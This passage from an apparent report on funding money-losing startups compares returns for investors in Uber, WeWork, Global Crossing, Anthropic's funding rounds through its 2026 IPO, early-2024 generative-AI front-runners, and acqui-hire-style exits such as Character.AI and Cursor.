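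Benchmark invested in Uber in 2011, when the company was worth about $60 million. At the 2019 offering price of $45 a share, Benchmark's 11% stake was worth about $6.8 billion. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had paid $48.77 a share in 2016, so its investment was down 8% after three years. The Japanese investment company SoftBank paid an average of $34.50 a share, mostly to existing shareholders in 2018. It sold its last shares in 2022 at an average of $41.47, a gain of 20% in about four years.

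### WeWork and the fiber-optic networks

WeWork rented offices on long leases, divided them up and rented them out on short ones. It had net losses of about $16 billion from 2018 through 2022. Those losses paid for a well-known brand and offices in more than 100 cities, but any landlord could offer something similar, and tenants could leave.

WeWork's 2019 prospectus listed $47 billion of future lease payments, about 15 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments was about 13 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies took on long obligations while their customers signed short contracts, but WeWork lost far more relative to its revenue. Its operating loss in the first half of 2019 was about 89 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with 3 cents at Anthropic in its third quarter.

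WeWork's valuation peaked at $47 billion in January 2019. The company abandoned its public offering that September and filed for bankruptcy in 2023, which wiped out its shareholders. SoftBank lost more than $11 billion on its shares. Some earlier holders did well because SoftBank bought about $1.5 billion of shares in 2021 from employees, early investors and Adam Neumann, the founder whose management had helped cause the offering to fail.

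Global Crossing, which laid fiber-optic cable under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and its shareholders got nothing. Its founder, Gary Winnick, had already sold more than $700 million of stock. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million.

In *Unicorns, Cheshire cats, and the new dilemmas of entrepreneurial finance*, Kenney and Zysman (2018) describe the fiber investments as premature but credit them with the cheap bandwidth on which YouTube and Facebook grew. Paying for the cable gave investors no stake in those companies. This is the clearest precedent for an AI boom in which the technology succeeds but its early investors lose their money.

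### Why a list of survivors proves little

In their article on the sale of Cursor, Wang and colleagues write that an existential crisis can "either kill a company or make it immortal." Their examples are Apple in the 1990s, Uber in the 2010s and Elon Musk's companies, all of which survived. They add that many promising startups failed to adapt, but they don't name any.

Suppose investors fund 100 companies, each of which loses $1 billion in pursuit of market position. Each success returns $40 billion, and each failure returns nothing. If four companies succeed, the investors get back $160 billion on their $100 billion. If two succeed, they get back $80 billion and lose a fifth of their money. Both cases include at least two big winners, so naming two famous successes doesn't show whether the strategy made money overall.

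To judge the strategy, an investor needs a list of companies drawn up before anyone knew the results. Kenney and Zysman cite the research company CB Insights, which counted 151 venture-funded startups selling technology to shops, including 30 in location analytics. If one of those 30 had come to dominate its field, people would now cite it as proof that the strategy works and forget the other 29.

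Even a complete list would not show whether the losses caused the success. Amazon might have done just as well with smaller losses and slower growth. Testing this would require comparing similar companies that spent at different rates, but the fastest spenders can usually raise money most easily because investors already think highly of them.

### What research on venture returns has found

A small share of venture investments produces much of the return. Correlation Ventures, a venture firm, examined more than 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than the investors had put in, 4% returned at least ten times the money and 0.4% at least 50 times. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, found a similar pattern at one large firm, where the 6% of investments that returned more than five times their cost produced about half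 of the gross returns.

Concentration alone does not justify funding large losses, because investors must still buy into the winners at prices low enough for the gains to cover the failures. In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Gompers and Lerner estimated that a doubling of inflows to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7% to 21%. They found little sign that the higher-priced companies went on to do better.

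Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reached a more favorable conclusion about hot markets in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). They followed startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those funded when many other startups were also getting money were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were valued more highly on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

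The pattern could simply mean that money is plentiful when good ideas are. To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount raised by buyout funds, which purchase mature companies. Pension funds and endowments tend to raise or cut their investment in buyout and venture funds at the same time, for reasons that have little to do with startups. The results suggested that abundant money itself led venture investors, even the most experienced, to back riskier and more original companies.

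If the same holds for the 2026 boom, it will produce more bankruptcies than usual and some unusually valuable companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured what happened to the startups, but not what investors earned after paying hot-market prices. In *Private Equity Performance* (2014), Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan found that the average venture fund from the 1990s beat the stock market, but the average fund from the 2000s underperformed it.

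Kenney and Zysman worry about the established businesses that compete with money-losing startups. They argue that an established business must make a profit to survive, while a startup only needs to keep its investors. Suppose a taxi company spends $9 per ride and charges $10. A startup spends $11 per ride but charges $8, and its investors cover the $3 loss. Riders switch, and the taxi company closes even though its costs are lower. If the startup then raises its price to $12, riders pay more than they did at the start.

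The startup's early investors may profit even if it can never sustain that price. Investors in each financing round judge the company by its growth, so the early investors can sell to later ones, or to the public, before anyone knows whether a ride makes money. Rising valuations also help a venture firm raise a larger fund and collect more fees. WeWork's early shareholders benefited in roughly this way.

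Kenney and Zysman show that sound companies can lose to subsidized ones, but they do not measure how often this happens. Customers may prefer the newcomer because its product is better, and its costs may fall as it grows. Their main comparison is between Amazon and Walmart, which had more than five times Amazon's operating income but half Amazon's market value. This gave Amazon room to cut prices, but Amazon was already profitable by then, so it is an imperfect example of a company funded at a loss. They also accept that some markets are better off with one dominant company, such as search, where a search engine improves with each search.

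### Anthropic's investors, round by round

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, lists the price per share that investors paid in earlier rounds. 东方财富网 (2026) reported that Anthropic had split each share into ten on September 17, so the table shows Forge's prices divided by ten. The last column assumes the investor kept every share.

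| Round | Date | Adjusted price per share | Value of each dollar at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $0.26 | $323 |
| Series B | From October 2021 | $1.12 | $74 |
| Series C | May 2023 | $1.12 | $74 |
| Series D | October 2023 | $3.00 | $28 |
| Series E | March 2025 | $5.61 | $15 |
| Series F | September 2025 | $14.10 | $5.89 |
| Series G | February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.20 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.41 |

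These are the main prices in each round. Some shares in later rounds cost much less, probably because they went to holders of notes that converted at an earlier price.

The figures already account for dilution because they compare prices per share. Anthropic's total valuation rose about 2,400-fold between the Series A round and the offering, but its share price rose 323-fold, so a Series A investor's percentage stake shrank to about 13% of its original size. This is far more dilution than the 50% assumed in the earlier break-even examples, yet the return was still very large.

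Investors who funded the losses did much better than those who waited. An investor who waited for an operating profit could not have invested before the second quarter of 2026. The Series H round closed that quarter, and its investors were up 41% at the offering price less than six months later. That is an excellent return for a growth investor, but Series E investors made 15 times their money in 20 months.

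Investors in the cheapest rounds also gained more in dollars. Series A investors put in about $125 million for shares worth $40 billion at $83 a share. The new-money investors in Series H put in about $59 billion and gained $24 billion.

The outcome was not obvious beforehand. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) cites an April 2024 memo in which investors at Bessemer Venture Partners warned that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets. Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion at the offering.

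The investors that gained the most were also suppliers. *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023. At the offering price, its stake was worth about $161 billion, or nine times as much. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic, while no venture firm owned more than 5%. Amazon and Google also expect Anthropic to pay them at least $231 billion for cloud computing, so their total benefit may be larger than their gain on the shares.

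Among the venture firms, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock. Lightspeed had invested more than $3.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (Dina, 2026), so its stake was worth about seven times what it had invested. Iconiq had invested more than $6 billion, and its shares were worth over $26 billion, or roughly four times as much.

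Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, counts only a handful of venture winners and names four firms with more than ten times their money: Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound Ventures and Menlo. His company sells venture firms software built on Claude. Forge, however, lists more than 50 investors in the Series C round, and any that kept those shares held stock worth 74 times what they paid. Many of these investors probably held stakes too small to be noticed. Forge's list includes Andreessen Horowitz, whose partners supply much of the argument for funding losses, but does not give the size of its stake.

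### Gains on paper and gains in cash

Most of Anthropic's investors had not yet received any cash. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Existing shareholders planned to sell only 23.6 million, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At $83 each, those 23.6 million shares were worth about $2 billion, while the shares that Amazon and Google kept were worth more than $300 billion. Dina also reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock, most of which they must have sold outside the offering.

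The clearest cash gain went to the creditors of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had put $500 million into Anthropic's Series B round through a related company. According to 投资界's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), the bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times their cost. At the 2026 offering price, those shares would have been worth about $37 billion.

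That sale was understandable, because the managers needed cash to repay creditors and nobody in 2024 could promise them a public offering at $83. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that the buyers stood to gain up to $35 billion. Their gain was much larger than the sellers', but it still depended on the share price when the buyers sold.

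That price moved a great deal in two weeks. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed the next day at $88.91 and fell below $83 by Thanksgiving. They reached $123.20 about a week later. If they settled at half the offering price, then for each dollar invested, Series H investors would have 70 cents and Series A investors would still have $161.

Other large offerings suggest that a fall is a serious possibility. Terrats cites a count showing that 11 of the 15 largest American offerings since 2006 traded below their offering price a year later. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, found that five of the six biggest technology offerings since Facebook's were below their first-day closing price after six months. Both samples are small, and Uber's shares recovered from a poor start. These results matter more to investors who paid $111.50 on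 the first morning than to those who paid $1.12 in 2023.

### The front-runners of early 2024

S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) provides a fairer test than Anthropic alone. In early 2024, S&P Global listed 14 leading generative-AI companies, most of them model developers with easy access to capital, and compared their valuations two years later. Because the list predates the results, it includes disappointments as well as winners.

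Nine of the 14 had stalled, and other companies had overtaken them. Of the ten that had raised the most money, three had gone bankrupt, lost much of their substance, or seen a larger company hire away their key staff. S&P Global thought only one of those three, the image-model company Stability AI, was recovering. Most of the other front-runners had not raised money again or had made major changes to their strategy.

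A company that has stopped raising money may have become profitable or found a smaller market, and S&P Global says stalling is not the same as failing. The change in valuation is still a poor result for investors who bought when the companies were fashionable. During the same two years, the number of private AI companies worth at least $1 billion reached 239, so the group's growth hid trouble at most of the early leaders.

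Anthropic was on the list, which changes the result for a diversified investor. Someone who had put $1 million into each of the 14 companies in March 2024, when Anthropic was selling shares at a split-adjusted $3, would have held Anthropic shares worth about $27.7 million at the offering. That is almost twice the $14 million invested, even if the other 13 companies had become worthless. Without Anthropic, the return would have depended on those 13, most of which had stalled.

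Few investors could have built that portfolio, since the best companies choose who invests in them and large funds invest very different amounts in each company. A fund that had split its money equally among the 13 other companies would have followed the same strategy and might have lost most of that money.

### Selling to a company that needs the startup

Investors can profit even if a startup never finds a lasting business, as Google's deal with Character.AI shows. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license the chatbot company's technology and rehire its founder, Noam Shazeer. Google did not buy the company, but Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion. They had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, so they received about 2.5 times their money in cash.

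Character.AI was losing money and controlled no layer of the technology. It had popular characters and a founder who had helped invent the design behind modern language models, and Google wanted the founder. Inflection's investors got back only about 1.1 to 1.5 times their money from a similar deal with Microsoft, depending on when they had invested. Such deals can save investors from a loss, but they do not reliably produce the returns a venture fund needs from its winners.

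Cursor's investors did much better. S&P Global reports that the valuation of its parent company, Anysphere, rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025. At SpaceX's price of $60 billion, someone who invested at $2.6 billion would have received at most 23 times their money, and someone who invested at $29.3 billion would have received at most about twice theirs. Later dilution would reduce both figures.

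In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it a fee of $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in compute. Cursor had a good coding model and millions of examples of how programmers work, but too few processors to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's company xAI, which had enormous data centers but a coding model that lagged behind its rivals'. Wang and her colleagues, whose firm had invested in Cursor, say the combination gives Cursor about ten times as much compute.

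Investors seeking control of a layer could have rejected Cursor because it relied on other companies' models, and those seeking profit could have rejected Character.AI because it made none. Yet each startup was worth more to one particular buyer than its own market position or accounts suggested. AMD's purchase of World Labs was another example. To estimate what such a buyer would pay, an investor would have to ask which large companies lack what the startup has, how long they would take to build it themselves, and whether more than one of them would bid.

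This is risky to depend on. Kenney and Zysman warned that if private funding and the stock market both dried up at once, promising startups would have to sell to the giants or fail, and a buyer who knows that can offer very little. A failed software company also leaves few assets to sell, mostly code and data. The high prices of 2024 to 2026 came when large companies had plenty of money and were afraid of falling behind.

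Investors' returns also depend on whether they are paid in cash or stock. Character.AI's investors received cash, but SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely in its own stock. SpaceX had gone public on June 12, 2026, four days before Musk confirmed the purchase. In November 2026, its shares were 14% below their first-day closing price, according to Phillips, and up to 797.6 million more were due to become available for sale on December 8. Cursor's investors received public shares, which are much easier to sell than the private shares they gave up, but they had no cash until they sold them.
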